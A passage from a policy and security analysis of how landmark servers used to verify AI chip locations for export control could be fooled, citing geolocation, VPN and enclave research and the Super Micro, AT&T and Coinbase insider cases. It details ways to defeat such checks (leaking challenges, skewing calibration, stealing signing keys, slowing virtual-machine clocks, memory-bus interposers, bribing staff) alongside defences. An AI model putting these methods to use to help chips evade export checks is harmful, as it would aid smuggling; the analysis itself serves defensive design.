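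The score provides much of that system's protection. When Kohls and Diaz left it out and let the attacker control 5% of the servers, between a third and a half of the false location claims succeeded. If 80 servers were timing another server, the attacker would have controlled about four of them. Averaging over many readings did not protect the system enough, because the attacker was also delaying replies to honest servers.

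### Leaking the challenge

A landmark can also help a smuggler without altering any readings. The check works because the chip cannot know the random number in the challenge until the challenge arrives. If the landmark gives the smuggler the number in advance, the chip can start preparing its reply before the landmark starts its clock.

In the Osaka example, a head start of about 39 ms (the difference between the two round trips) is enough to make the Shanghai chip appear to be in Tokyo. The signature is genuine and the clock is accurate, so an auditor who tested the clock or searched the records for altered times would find nothing wrong. Running the timing program in a secure enclave would help only if the enclave also kept the number secret until it started the clock.

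This can happen even if the landmark's operator is honest. Kohls and Diaz require an unpredictable random number, and a faulty random-number generator would break that requirement just as a leak would. Roeschlin and colleagues also rely on an unpredictable number. They assume, too, that the machine's secret key exists in only one place, since a device near the landmark with a copy of the key could answer quickly without knowing the number in advance.

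In Kohls and Diaz's design, each landmark generates its own random numbers, so a leak from one landmark affects only that landmark's readings. A central office might find it simpler to send the same challenge to every landmark, but then one leak would let the chip answer all of them early, and a quorum rule would count every honest landmark's reading as support for the false location.

### Spoiling the calibration

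A bad landmark can influence checks it takes no part in, because any calibration measurement that involves it may be false. Some of the systems that Irain and colleagues review build one model from all the landmarks' data, so the error reaches every circle. In others, each landmark builds its own model but still relies on measurements to and from its neighbours.

The damage depends on how the software draws the curve. Sheng and colleagues use the greatest distance observed at each delay, and their curve never falls as the delay increases. A bad landmark that overstates its distance can add a point above the honest ones. The curve then stays at that false distance for longer delays until the honest distances reach it, which enlarges the circles and causes more honest chips to fail.

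The speed of light limits how much a bad landmark can exaggerate distances. In Sheng and colleagues' data, a round trip of 30 ms corresponded to distances from about 400 km to 1,500 km. A bad landmark could claim 2,500 km at that delay without arousing suspicion, because light in fibre could travel up to 3,000 km each way in that time. Software can automatically reject any claim beyond that. At worst, exaggerated distances cancel the benefit of calibration and return the regulator to the simple speed-of-light formula.

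That would still be a serious loss. With 450 landmarks, Sheng and colleagues could place about 95% of honest machines within 1,000 km of their claimed locations using the calibrated curve, but only about 67% using the speed of light in fibre.

The opposite error is more dangerous. If a bad landmark overstates delays or understates distances, its points fall below the honest ones. These points don't affect a curve drawn through the greatest distances, but some systems fit a line or curve through the middle of the data, and the false points pull it down. The circles around honest landmarks are then too small, and a smuggled chip can pass the check even when its delay is measured accurately.

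In the Osaka example, the error would have to be very large. To exclude China, the software would have to convert a one-way time of 24.24 ms into less than 960 km, which implies a signal travelling at about 13% of the speed of light. Kohls and Diaz give a normal range of 22% to 67% for internet signals, so even a basic check of the curve should reveal the problem. Near a border such as Kaliningrad's, an error of a few dozen kilometres could be enough and would be much harder to notice.

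A bad landmark's false measurements will still affect the curve after the landmark is removed, and the remaining landmarks will go on using them unless the operator recalibrates. Sheng and colleagues calibrate each landmark once, before it starts checking machines. Kohls and Diaz calculate their speed model once and keep it until the internet changes substantially.

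## How do we know a landmark is where it is said to be?

A landmark with an honest operator and an accurate clock can still pass a smuggled chip if its recorded position is wrong. Someone may type the wrong coordinates into the register, or move the server to another data centre and forget to update the entry. The registered internet address may belong to a machine that forwards traffic to a server elsewhere. An operator that rents its server can usually rely only on the hosting company to say where it is, which may be mistaken or lying.

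In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald explains the location check using the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. Suppose the landmark for that chip is registered in Kuala Lumpur but is really in Shenzhen, in southern China, about 2,500 km away, and a smuggled chip in Shenzhen answers it in 1 ms. That response time shows that the chip is within 100 km of the landmark, but the software wrongly concludes that it is within 100 km of Kuala Lumpur. The nearest large piece of Chinese territory to Kuala Lumpur, the island of Hainan, is about 1,900 km away, so the check would pass any chip in China that answered this landmark in less than about 19 ms.

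The error might be noticed because it also affects honest customers. A chip in Kuala Lumpur needs at least 25 ms to answer a server in Shenzhen, so its circle reaches Hainan and it fails. If this were Malaysia's only landmark, every honest customer's chips there would fail and somebody would probably investigate. But a chip needs only one circle free of forbidden territory, so honest customers' chips would pass if Malaysia had a second, correctly placed landmark, and nobody would have a reason to check the first.

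### False claims by VPN companies

The best evidence of deliberately false server positions comes from virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a customer's traffic through a server in another country. According to Carnegie Mellon University, its researcher Zachary Weinberg was using VPNs to study censorship when he noticed that he could reach gambling sites, which Saudi Arabia usually blocks, through a server supposedly in that country. The server was in a data centre in Germany.

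Weinberg, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *How to Catch when Proxies Lie*, then tested 2,269 servers belonging to seven VPN companies, which claimed to cover 222 countries and territories. From a computer in Frankfurt, they connected through each server to landmarks in the RIPE Atlas network. They used three landmarks per continent to identify each server's continent, then 25 more chosen at random within it. Each reading included the travel time from Frankfurt to the VPN server, which they estimated by having the Frankfurt computer contact itself through the server, and then subtracted. They then looked for the region where the largest consistent group of circles overlapped. On 190 test computers with self-reported positions, the region always included the reported position, although they had refined the method after seeing earlier versions fail on the same computers.

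For 638 of the VPN servers (28%), the region did not touch the advertised country, and 401 of those were on a different continent. The advertised country was credible for 989 (44%). The other 642 were uncertain, usually because the region covered several countries. The paper's abstract rounds the false share up to a third.

False claims were most common in countries where servers are hard to rent. The ten countries that the companies claimed most often accounted for 84% of the credible cases and only 11% of the false ones. A landmark network cannot use only countries where servers are easy to rent, because it needs servers close to restricted borders.

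Commercial databases that match internet addresses to places would have missed the problem. For one VPN company, the timings supported at most 61% of the advertised locations, while five such databases matched between 91% and 99% of them. Weinberg and colleagues suspect that VPN companies had influenced the databases but have no hard evidence. Whatever the cause, a regulator should not count a database entry as independent confirmation of a landmark's position.

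The 28% figure is a poor guide to how many AI chip landmarks would be misplaced. Five of the seven companies were among the 20 that claimed the most countries, and many VPN customers only want to appear to be abroad so they can watch foreign television. *An Empirical Analysis of the Commercial VPN Ecosystem* (Khan, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2018) found the problem at only 10% of the providers studied. A company renting out a landmark has less to gain from lying about the landmark's location, though it might save money by filling a Malaysian contract from a data centre it already has elsewhere.

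### Mistakes in measurement networks

RIPE Atlas is a closer comparison, since its hosts have no obvious reason to lie. Its probes are small devices or programs, mostly run by volunteers. It also has a smaller number of anchors, which organisations host on approved hardware. Hosts report a probe's position by placing a pin on a map, and have to move the pin themselves if they move the probe.

Weinberg and colleagues used the anchors as landmarks and described their documented positions as accurate. Darwich and colleagues checked those positions in 2023, and *Rooting Out Incorrect RIPE Atlas Probe Geolocations* (Izhikevich, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes their method. Darwich's team timed the anchors against one another and looked for replies that arrived faster than light in fibre could have covered the stated distance. They removed anchors with impossible timings, repeating the process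 until no impossible timings remained, then tested the ordinary probes against the remaining anchors. In total, they removed nine of 723 anchors and 96 of about 10,000 probes.

That is an error rate of about 1.2% for anchors. At that rate, a network of 40 landmarks would have roughly a 40% chance of containing at least one at a false position. The true rate could be higher, because this method detects only errors large enough to produce impossible timings.

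Izhikevich and colleagues ran a larger check, which in the latest version of their paper covers January 2019 to April 2026. They compared probes with about 2,100 DNS root servers, which sit at the top of the system that turns website names into addresses. Each probe already contacts these servers every four minutes, so the team could use stored readings. They counted a probe as misplaced only if its timings to root servers run by at least two organisations were impossible from its stated location, and they allowed 100 km for imprecise coordinates.

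Even with those allowances, 731 probes (2.4%) had an impossible registered location at some point, and roughly half of those were off by more than 1,000 km. The number of misplaced probes rose from 22 in January 2019 to 155 in April 2026. Some had been registered in the wrong place from the day their hosts set them up, and others had moved. One probe registered in Germany went offline briefly in 2022 and, when it came back, was getting replies from Bangkok in under 10 ms. Its host changed the entry to Brunei in April 2023, more than a year after the timings had become impossible. Half of the hosts who corrected their entries took more than 13 weeks to do so.

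The team reported 258 misplaced probes to their hosts through RIPE Atlas. Of the 103 hosts who responded, 93 corrected the position and ten denied that it was wrong. Four of those ten said their probe ran on a rented virtual server whose country they had confirmed. The team checked all ten cases and found that the stated country might well be right but the stated city still looked wrong. Probes on hosting companies' networks were about 2.5 times as likely as other probes to be misplaced.

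This is a problem for AI chip landmarks because several designs would use rented servers. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) suggests virtual private servers or cloud servers for timing, and the implementation plan *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends renting from cloud providers to save money. The plan requires landmarks to have "verifiable locations" but does not explain how to verify them.

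The root servers are probably the best available stand-in for professionally run landmarks, because their operators have to meet strict technical and administrative standards. Izhikevich and colleagues tested them from 294 measurement machines whose positions they had confirmed with the machines' installers. They found one root server whose timings were impossible for its listed location in Concepción, Chile. Its operator provisionally agreed that it was probably in Santiago, about 430 km away. One known error among some 2,100 servers is a far better record than the volunteers', though the test would have missed small errors.

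Because of that single error, the team would have wrongly flagged 53 probes near Santiago as misplaced if it had accepted evidence from only one root server operator. Mistakes spread in the same way in an earlier test of RIPE's own location tool, where 33 misplaced probes out of 2,000 put 4.3% of the 8,000 addresses at risk of being assigned to the wrong city.

### Timing landmarks against one another

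An AI chip network could run the same kind of check on its own landmarks with almost no extra work, because calibration already requires them to time one another. If two landmarks are registered as *d* km apart, the round trip between them must take at least *d*/100 ms. A faster reply means that at least one of the two registered positions is wrong.

In the Malaysian example, a landmark in Taipei would be about 3,200 km from Kuala Lumpur, so it should never get a reply from there in less than 32 ms. A server in Shenzhen, about 800 km from Taipei, could reply in as little as 8 ms. A single reading of, for example, 15 ms would rule out the registered position.

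There are innocent explanations to rule out first. Izhikevich and colleagues excluded probes connected through Starlink, because signals between satellites travel through a vacuum and can travel faster than light does in fibre. The reply may also be a forgery. Abdou and colleagues, cited by Weinberg and colleagues, altered replies to ordinary pings so that some landmarks calculated times shorter than the real ones. Landmarks should therefore exchange signed random challenges with each other, as they do with chips.

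An impossible reading also doesn't show which landmark is misplaced. When Izhikevich and colleagues re-examined the probes that Darwich's team had removed, they found three cases where the anchor seemed to be at fault. The usual solution is to keep the largest group of landmarks whose readings are consistent with each other and discard the rest. Alpay and Alpay did this with the one RIPE Atlas probe whose position was impossible, which was easy to identify because they had 168 others to compare it with. But if a country has only three landmarks, and two are in the same data centre whose location is recorded wrongly, this method could discard the correctly placed one.

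A slow reading, however, does not prove where a landmark is, and the same is true for a chip. If the server in Shenzhen takes 40 ms to answer Taipei, because the route is bad or someone is delaying its replies, the timing is also consistent with the server being in Kuala Lumpur. The cross-check is therefore good at finding mistakes but much weaker at detecting deception.

Even a landmark whose location is wrong by honest mistake can pass because no other landmark is close enough to expose the error. Izhikevich and colleagues repeated their test for the same ten days in 2023 that Darwich's team had used. Each method flagged 96 probes, but only 63 were flagged by both. Some of the difference came from missing data, but most came from the locations of the reference servers. The probes flagged only by Darwich's team were on average 150 km closer to the anchors than to the root servers, while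 those flagged only by the root server test were on average 234 km closer to the root servers.

Suppose the usual route between two landmarks makes the round trip take twice the theoretical minimum time. A landmark 300 km from its neighbour would then produce a circle with a radius of 600 km, and a false position anywhere inside that circle would pass the check. The check would catch a server in Shenzhen that is reported to be in Kuala Lumpur, but not one in Kaliningrad that is reported to be in Gdansk.

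To confirm a new landmark's position, an honest landmark nearby must get a fast reply from it. If a server known to be in Kuala Lumpur gets a signed reply from the new landmark in 1 ms, the machine that signed it is within 100 km, so it cannot be in Shenzhen. The precision depends on how close the known server is. In another of Alpay and Alpay's tests, the nearest responding landmark could place a rented processor only within 298 km, compared with 79 km in the run where a landmark was closer.

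The signature has to come from the same machine that times the chips. Otherwise, a small computer in Kuala Lumpur with a copy of the key could answer the other landmarks while a server in Shenzhen timed the chips. The key therefore has to be locked to one piece of hardware.

Kohls and Diaz's system checks servers' locations by assigning random pairs of them to time each other. In simulations, it still protected against false location claims when up to 20% of the servers were malicious, and in a trial with several thousand real servers the median error was 60 km. An AI chip network with a few dozen landmarks would have far fewer neighbours to compare, so its operators would need to know some of the landmarks' positions by other means.

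### Establishing the first positions

Physical inspection is the most convincing of the other means. Avellar and Grunewald rate it highly for checking chips but consider it too expensive for routine use. The cost matters less for landmarks, since there might be only a few dozen to visit. They advise chip inspectors to get the names and credentials of company representatives in advance and to check that the equipment works, and this advice would also apply to landmarks. In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection.

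An inspector could check that a server is the landmark, and not just labelled as it, by connecting a laptop to it and sending a signed challenge. A valid reply within 0.1 ms would show that the machine holding the key was within 10 km, so the server in the rack could not be forwarding the challenge to another country. A video tour would be cheaper, but the server room shown could be anywhere, even if the feed were live. Avellar and Grunewald suggest having staff hold up a code to show that the feed is live, but they warn that AI can now generate convincing live video.

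An inspection proves only where the server was that day. Regularly measuring delays between landmarks can cover the time between inspections, because moving a server usually changes its delays to all the others. These measurements can also distinguish a move from a correction to the register. Izhikevich and colleagues describe a probe whose registered location changed from California to Virginia in 2023 while its delays stayed the same, so it had almost certainly been in Virginia all along.

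Data centre records are easier to get but are weaker evidence. Weinberg and colleagues used a list of known data centres to settle some uncertain cases, such as a region that covered parts of Chile and Argentina but contained data centres only in Chile. Such a list shows where a server could plausibly be, which helps if the operator is honest, but it can't confirm that a particular server is in a particular building. Contracts and invoices come from the company whose claim is in doubt. Even good records may be imprecise. Of the root servers that responded to Izhikevich and colleagues, 9.5% were listed at default coordinates taken from airport codes.

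An operator that installs its own hardware has better information about where it is than one that rents, because its own staff have seen the machine in place. If the landmark is a rented virtual server, the hosting company can move it to another site without changing anything the customer can see. This is a good reason to own at least some of the landmarks.

Authenticated satellite signals would be more practical for locating landmarks than for locating chips. The implementation plan suggests using Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, which can sign its navigation data so that receivers can recognise crude forgeries. The receiver needs an antenna with a view of the sky, and it is much easier to install antennas for a few dozen landmarks than at every data centre that has AI chips. But the signal gives the position of the antenna, not the server. A dishonest host could put the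 antenna on a roof in Kuala Lumpur and send its output to a server in Shenzhen, so somebody would still have to inspect the connection between them.

Standards for signed location statements do not solve this problem either. A draft internet standard by Richardson (2026) defines a format for stating where a machine is, but does not specify how to determine that position.

### Locating a rented server from the inside

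*GeoFINDR* (Ider and Laurent, 2025) offers a method for customers who cannot visit the data centre. A program that the customer runs on the rented server measures delays to about 15 RIPE Atlas anchors spread around the claimed location. It then looks for other anchors with similar delays to the same 15, assuming that machines with similar delays are probably close together. It averages the positions of these other anchors, weighting each according to its delay from the server, and repeats the process from the result until the estimate moves by less than a set distance, typically 100 km.

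They tested it on one computer at a university campus in Evry, about 25 km south of Paris. They gave the program the true location once and a false one 23 times, with false locations ranging from nearby Paris to London, Tokyo and Melbourne. With the Paris anchors available, the estimate was on average about 22 km from the true location.

When the Paris anchors were then removed, the nearest remaining ones were 135 km and 185 km away. The average error rose to 164 km for the false claims and 304 km for the true one. The program could still show that a machine near Paris was not in Tokyo. But it treats a gap of more than 100 km between the claimed and estimated positions as a sign of lying, so it would have flagged the honest server too.

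This method would help a regulator catch a hosting company that had put a rented landmark in the wrong region without trying to hide it. It is much less useful for establishing the first trusted positions, because it assumes the anchors' positions are already verified. The only deception tested was a false claimed location. Ider and Laurent assume that a dishonest host may have fast private lines, but they leave tests of those lines, VPN tunnels and tampering to future work. The method also estimates the most likely position instead of setting a firm limit on where the landmark could be, so added delays could shift its answer.

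### Extending trust from a few inspected sites

A practical network would probably inspect a few landmarks and use them to confirm others nearby, but each step adds uncertainty. If an inspected landmark gets a reply from a second one in 1 ms, the second is within 100 km of it. A third that replies to the second in 1 ms could be up to 200 km from the inspected one.

The regulator has to add this uncertainty to every circle. If a landmark might be up to *u* km from its recorded position, the limit on the chip's distance from that recorded position becomes:

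distance in km ≤ 100 × RTT in milliseconds + *u*

An uncertainty of 100 km in a landmark's position hardly matters in Kuala Lumpur, where it lowers the longest acceptable reply time from about 19 ms to 18 ms. In Gdansk, the same uncertainty would equal the whole distance to Kaliningrad, about 100 km away, so an honest chip could not reply fast enough to pass. Landmarks near restricted borders therefore need their own inspections, while a fast reply to a trusted neighbour may be enough for those further away.

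## How could a landmark be hacked or its operator bought?

An inspector can confirm that a landmark is in Kuala Lumpur without learning who controls it. A smuggler could break into the server over the internet, copy its signing key, interfere with its clock or open its case. Paying someone who already has access may be easier.

### Breaking in over the internet

A landmark has to exchange messages with networks that suspected smugglers run, so an attacker can look for a flaw in the software that handles those messages. An attacker who gained full control of the server could change a measured time before the landmark signs it, and the false reading would then carry a genuine signature.

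IAPS proposes running only the landmark program on each server, which is a good start because every extra program gives an attacker another possible way in. The landmark program could also be smaller than IAPS suggests. In its outline, landmarks authenticate chips, calculate distances and coordinate with one another or with a central server. But a landmark only has to send the challenge, time the response and sign the measured time. If it sent the signed raw times to another machine that did the rest, an attacker would have less code to search for flaws.

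If the landmark always starts the exchange, its firewall can refuse every connection from a stranger. Avellar and Grunewald's plan lacks this protection because exporters or chip users send the first message. A separate server could receive those messages and tell the landmark which chip to contact.

Minimal software doesn't prevent the misuse of legitimate access. Somebody has to log in to repair the server and install updates, and an attacker with that person's password doesn't need a software flaw. If the same few people maintain several dozen identical servers, one stolen password might give an attacker access to all of them.

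### Stealing the signing key

A digital signature proves that the signer holds a particular key, but not where the signer is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that if someone extracts an AI chip's private key, other chips can impersonate that chip and falsify its location. Likewise, someone who extracts a landmark's private key could use a server elsewhere to impersonate the landmark.

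A smuggler who had the Osaka landmark's key could use a laptop anywhere in the world to sign a statement that the Shanghai chip had answered Osaka in 9.3 ms. The regulator's software would accept the signature as valid. The real landmark would keep working normally, and an inspector would find its position, software and clock in order.

In designs where the chip does the timing, a machine in Shanghai with the Osaka landmark's key could reply to the chip almost at once, and the chip would calculate that it was next to the Osaka landmark.

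The central system can make forgery harder by keeping track of every challenge. If one report is due from Osaka and two conflicting ones arrive, something is wrong. The operator can then issue a new key, but earlier readings may also have been forged. Copying a key leaves the original in place, so nobody may know when the theft happened, and the regulator would have to recheck every chip that the landmark had passed since the key was last known to be safe.

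Operators can keep the key in a hardware security module, a device that produces signatures internally and never releases the key. An attacker who controls the server can't copy the key, but can still use the module to sign false times. The attacker must then keep control of the real server for as long as they need false readings, which gives the operator more chances to notice. A module that measured the time itself and signed only its own measurements would be better.

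Someone who could take a module away and work on it might still extract its key. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper-proofing for both AI chips and server enclosures among the problems that still need work. The modules are worth having anyway, because a technician working in somebody else's rack has far less time than a researcher at a laboratory bench.

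*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes enclosures that would destroy an AI chip if anyone tried to extract its key. That is drastic for an expensive chip, but a landmark costs a few thousand dollars and its enclosure would only need to erase the key, so a false alarm would mean a repair visit.

### Controlling a rented server's clock

On a rented virtual server, the hosting company's software runs between the customer's program and the processor. Processors measure time with a counter that ticks at a fixed rate, and Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025) explain in *TriHaRd* that the host's software can shift or scale the value each virtual machine reads. Hosts have ordinary reasons to do this, such as adjusting the time when a virtual machine moves from one processor core to another. A dishonest host could use the same feature to make a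 long round trip look short.

To make the Shanghai chip appear to be in Tokyo, the Osaka landmark's clock would have to run at about a fifth of its proper speed, so that it measured 48.5 ms as 9.3 ms. A clock that always ran this slowly would be easy to detect, because it would lose about 48 minutes every hour and would make a chip in Tokyo appear to be within 180 km of Osaka, when the cities are about 400 km apart. A brief slowdown during one chip's reply would be much harder to notice. Bettinger and colleagues assume roughly this kind of attacker, whose clock runs slow but jumps to the correct time when necessary.

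Secure enclaves don't automatically solve the problem. In Intel SGX, which protects individual programs, the time source is outside the protected area. First-generation SGX had to get the time from unprotected software. The second generation can read the processor's time counter directly, but the operating system can interrupt the enclave, and the host can change the counter before the enclave resumes. Some systems get the time from a separate security chip, but it takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds to supply a verified timestamp, which is longer than many of the round trips a landmark has to measure.

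Bettinger and colleagues propose having enclaves on several machines compare their clocks with one another and with a remote time server. The method works as long as an attacker controls the operating systems of fewer than half the machines. It improves on an earlier system, Triad, in which one compromised machine could push the other machines' clocks arbitrarily far into the future.

The new method still allows a clock to differ from the time server by up to 0.96 ms. If all of that error fell within one reading, the distance would be wrong by 96 km, which would be tolerable in Kuala Lumpur but not in Gdansk. The machines in the paper's example are also all in one cloud data centre, where a dishonest hosting company could control every one of them.

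Newer enclaves that protect a whole virtual machine, including Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, guard the clock against the host. They are the better choice for a rented landmark, although they contain more code that must be free of flaws. Alternatively, the operator can own the server and run the timing program directly on it, which removes the hosting company's software.

### The system that combines the readings

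Someone who takes over the central system can falsify the result for any chip without altering any readings. They could change a chip's registered location, relax the time limit for one city or delete the warning that follows a failed check. A quorum rule does not protect against this, because the attacker controls the software that applies it.

Saboteurs and extortionists, as well as smugglers, might want this access. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* considers chips that restrict themselves when they cannot confirm that they are in a permitted place. Whoever controls the landmarks could effectively shut down a particular chip by refusing to answer it. The paper suggests hiding the chip's identity from the landmark, but an export check has to identify the chip it is timing. If a failed check leads only to an investigation, an attacker can do much less damage.

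The best defence is probably to let a second organisation repeat the calculation. If every landmark sent its signed readings to BIS as well as to the operator, BIS could work out each result and compare it with the operator's. A hacker who altered the operator's results would then also have to alter BIS's in the same way, or steal the landmarks' keys. This would add little data, since each reading is only a few numbers. BIS could not repeat the calculation if Nvidia gave it results without the individual timings.

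### Opening the case

Physical access gives an attacker more options. IAPS mentions two long-established types of attack, reading a running computer's memory through a hardware connection and recovering data from the memory after cutting the power. Enclaves encrypt their memory, which should make both much less useful. But in 2025, three research projects showed that this encryption can fail against someone who can reach the server's circuit board.

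Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail each placed a small device between the processor and its memory. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says the device costs less than €50 and the attack leaves no trace. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract the key that an SGX server uses for remote attestation. The enclaves that guard the clock are TDX and SEV-SNP. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that TEE.fail extended this work to both of them and to newer memory.

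Theft of the attestation key may be worse than theft of any other secret in the enclave, because an attacker could use the key to certify an altered timing program as the approved one. The landmark would still pass the regulator's software check, and the regulator would wrongly take that as evidence that the program was unaltered.

The chip companies do not regard this as a failure of their products. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that, for the same reason, it plans no mitigation. The security writer Bruce Schneier disagrees, and argues in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against.

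The companies' position is reasonable for a cloud customer who mainly fears remote hackers, but it is not much help for a landmark, where the suspects may include the company that owns the building. KU Leuven names data-centre maintenance staff as one route to the necessary access. An untraceable attack is also a particular worry with covert adversaries, because fear of discovery would otherwise restrain them.

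Enclaves still make attacks harder for a hacker who can't get into the building and for an administrator who works remotely. According to a news report that Schneier quotes, TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, so it would be harder to use on a landmark with well-protected software. This is less reassuring on a rented server if the hosting company also manages the operating system.

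Caged racks therefore remain necessary even with an enclave inside them. A cage keeps out other customers and passers-by, but it doesn't stop the building's own technicians if they hold a key. Avellar and Grunewald describe cameras that the International Atomic Energy Agency puts in tamper-indicating containers to watch nuclear material, and they recommend placing cameras so that each one is in another's view. Their recommendation is meant for AI chips, but watching a few dozen landmark cages would cost far less than watching whole data centres.

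Downtime can also be a sign of tampering, because fitting a device between the processor and the memory would normally mean switching the server off. An operator could inspect the landmark after any unexplained outage and replace its keys before accepting its readings again. Some of these visits would be wasted, because data centres also lose power for innocent reasons.

### What a corrupt insider could be worth

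The Super Micro case is the clearest public evidence of how much is at stake. In an indictment of March 2026, summarised in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. They say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

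One defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Another, Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The third, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the indictment.

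By IAPS's highest estimates, a landmark costs $9,500 to install and run for a year. The servers that allegedly went to China in those few weeks were worth more than 50,000 times as much. Just 1% of their value would give a smuggler about $5 million to spend on corrupting the location check.

A smuggler would have to pay an insider enough to make up for the risk of losing a career or going to prison, so the server's price doesn't show what an attack would cost. There is no public estimate of that payment for a landmark technician. But the alleged scheme does show how much trouble smugglers will take to defeat a check. Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of dummy servers for an audit by the manufacturer, then reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. Delay-based checks would have made the dummies useless, because a dummy cannot sign a challenge, but the checks would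 also have given the smugglers a reason to direct the same effort at landmarks.

Corrupting a landmark would require a longer commitment than staging a warehouse. The dummies only had to be convincing on the day of an inspection, but a false location would have to pass every check for as long as the chip remained in use. The bribed employee might leave the job or ask for more money. But one cooperative employee could support false locations for every smuggled chip registered near that landmark, including those from later shipments.

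### Two companies whose staff took bribes

AT&T used to lock the phones it sold so that they worked only on its network. Muhammad Fahd paid AT&T employees to remove the locks and sold the unlocking service to the public. The Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme* says the scheme ran for seven years, unlocked nearly two million phones and cost AT&T more than $200 million. A judge sentenced Fahd to 12 years in prison.

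iDrop News' *AT&T Loses $200 Million from Employees Adhering to Bribes* puts the total bribes at $1 million. That is about 50 cents for each phone, against a loss to AT&T of about $100. It is also about 0.2% of the value of the servers that prosecutors say went to China in those few weeks of 2025. Fahd found the first employee through Facebook in 2012 and paid that person to recruit others.

At first, the employees unlocked phones on request. The Record reports that this ended in April 2013, when AT&T introduced a new procedure and the bribed employees left or lost their jobs. Fahd then hired a developer to write malware and went back to bribing staff. Schneier's *AT&T Employees Took Bribes to Unlock Smartphones* quotes charges that employees installed both malware and unauthorised hardware on the company's network. Removing the corrupt employees stopped the fraud only until Fahd found new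 ones, and the new method needed less help from them per phone.

A technician at a landmark network would take a risk each time they altered a reading by hand, but might take that risk only once by installing a program on the central system to alter readings automatically. The operator should therefore require two people to approve any software change, and regularly check that the running program matches the approved one.

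In the second case, Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, told the Securities and Exchange Commission in May 2025 that someone had paid several contractors or employees in overseas support roles to collect customer data. It estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million. In the preceding months, Coinbase had detected individual staff looking at records without a business reason and had dismissed them. It concluded that the incidents were part of one campaign only after it received an extortion email.

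Coinbase was better than AT&T at noticing misconduct but still slow to see how far the problem went. If a landmark operator catches one technician altering times, it should look for payments to others before assuming the matter is closed.

Neither case gives a reliable price for corrupting a landmark. Both involved support staff, who were numerous and had routine access to valuable systems. A landmark operator would have fewer people to watch and could pay them better. Both cases were also discovered, so we can't tell from them how often bribery goes unnoticed.

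Landmark operators lack the strong financial reasons to investigate that AT&T and Coinbase had, which could make detection harder. AT&T was losing customers' payments, and Coinbase's customers were at risk of theft. A landmark operator loses nothing when a smuggled chip passes the location check, and its customers don't complain because only the people who wanted the false result know about it.

### Pressure without a bribe

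An operator may also want chips to pass for its own reasons. If Nvidia runs the landmarks, a failed check may mean an angry customer, a lost order or awkward questions from BIS. Without falsifying any readings, managers could set a generous time limit, accept a customer's explanation for slow replies or leave an inconclusive result alone for months. Each decision might look sensible, particularly since chips that are where they should be often reply slowly.

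Data centres have a different conflict of interest. IAPS recommends putting landmarks in data centres to reduce delay, so some would probably share a building with the chips they check. A landmark would bring in only a few thousand dollars a year in fees and maintenance, while a customer with thousands of AI processors could be one of the building's most valuable. If that customer asked the data centre's managers to interfere with the landmark, they would have an obvious financial reason to consider it, and their technicians could reach both the landmark and the chips.

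Housing the landmark separately from the chips reduces accuracy very little. A landmark 20 km away, in a building with a different owner, adds only about 0.2 ms to the shortest possible round trip. The timing margin in most cities is large enough to allow this. In Gdansk the margin is less than 1 ms, so a regulator there might have to accept a landmark closer to the chips and guard it more carefully.

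Nvidia's reputation, however, gives it a reason to keep the checks accurate. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, reports that Super Micro's shares fell by roughly 12% in after-hours trading on the news, even though prosecutors had not charged the company. Nvidia said that compliance was a "top priority" and that it provides no service or support for illegally diverted systems. A scandal over falsified location checks could hurt Nvidia more than losing a few customers, because it might persuade Congress to remove the checks from the company's control.

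Some evidence also suggests that sellers turn away suspicious buyers. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* quotes Nvidia as saying that the would-be smugglers in that case failed its vetting and received no processors from it. This is Nvidia's own account, but a company interested only in sales would have had little reason to refuse them.

Reputation restrains companies more than it restrains their employees. According to the indictment, the Super Micro defendants, who included a board member and the general manager of the company's Taiwan office, used false documents to deceive its compliance team. If the allegations are true, seniority and a personal stake in the company did not keep them honest. The threat of prison should have more effect on individuals, and the most serious charge carries up to 20 years. That threat is weaker for people abroad. Fahd faced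 trial only after Hong Kong extradited him, and a technician at a foreign data centre might expect never to appear in an American court.

The law also gives manufacturers mixed incentives. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are generally not liable for what happens after a distributor resells their chips, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them. Exporters must ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out. A failed location check would plausibly count as a warning sign. A manufacturer that runs landmarks therefore risks acquiring knowledge that makes it liable for later sales to the same buyer, which gives it a reason to prefer vague results to clear ones. The rule against deliberate ignorance discourages this, but it would be difficult to prove that a company chose a lenient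 time limit on purpose. BIS could avoid much of that difficulty by setting the limits itself and requiring operators to report every failed or inconclusive check.

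## What can a host government do to landmarks on its soil?

A host government may be able to corrupt a landmark legally, using a court order where a smuggler would need a bribe. A technician who obeys the order need not fear prison, and the court may forbid anyone to warn the landmark's operator.

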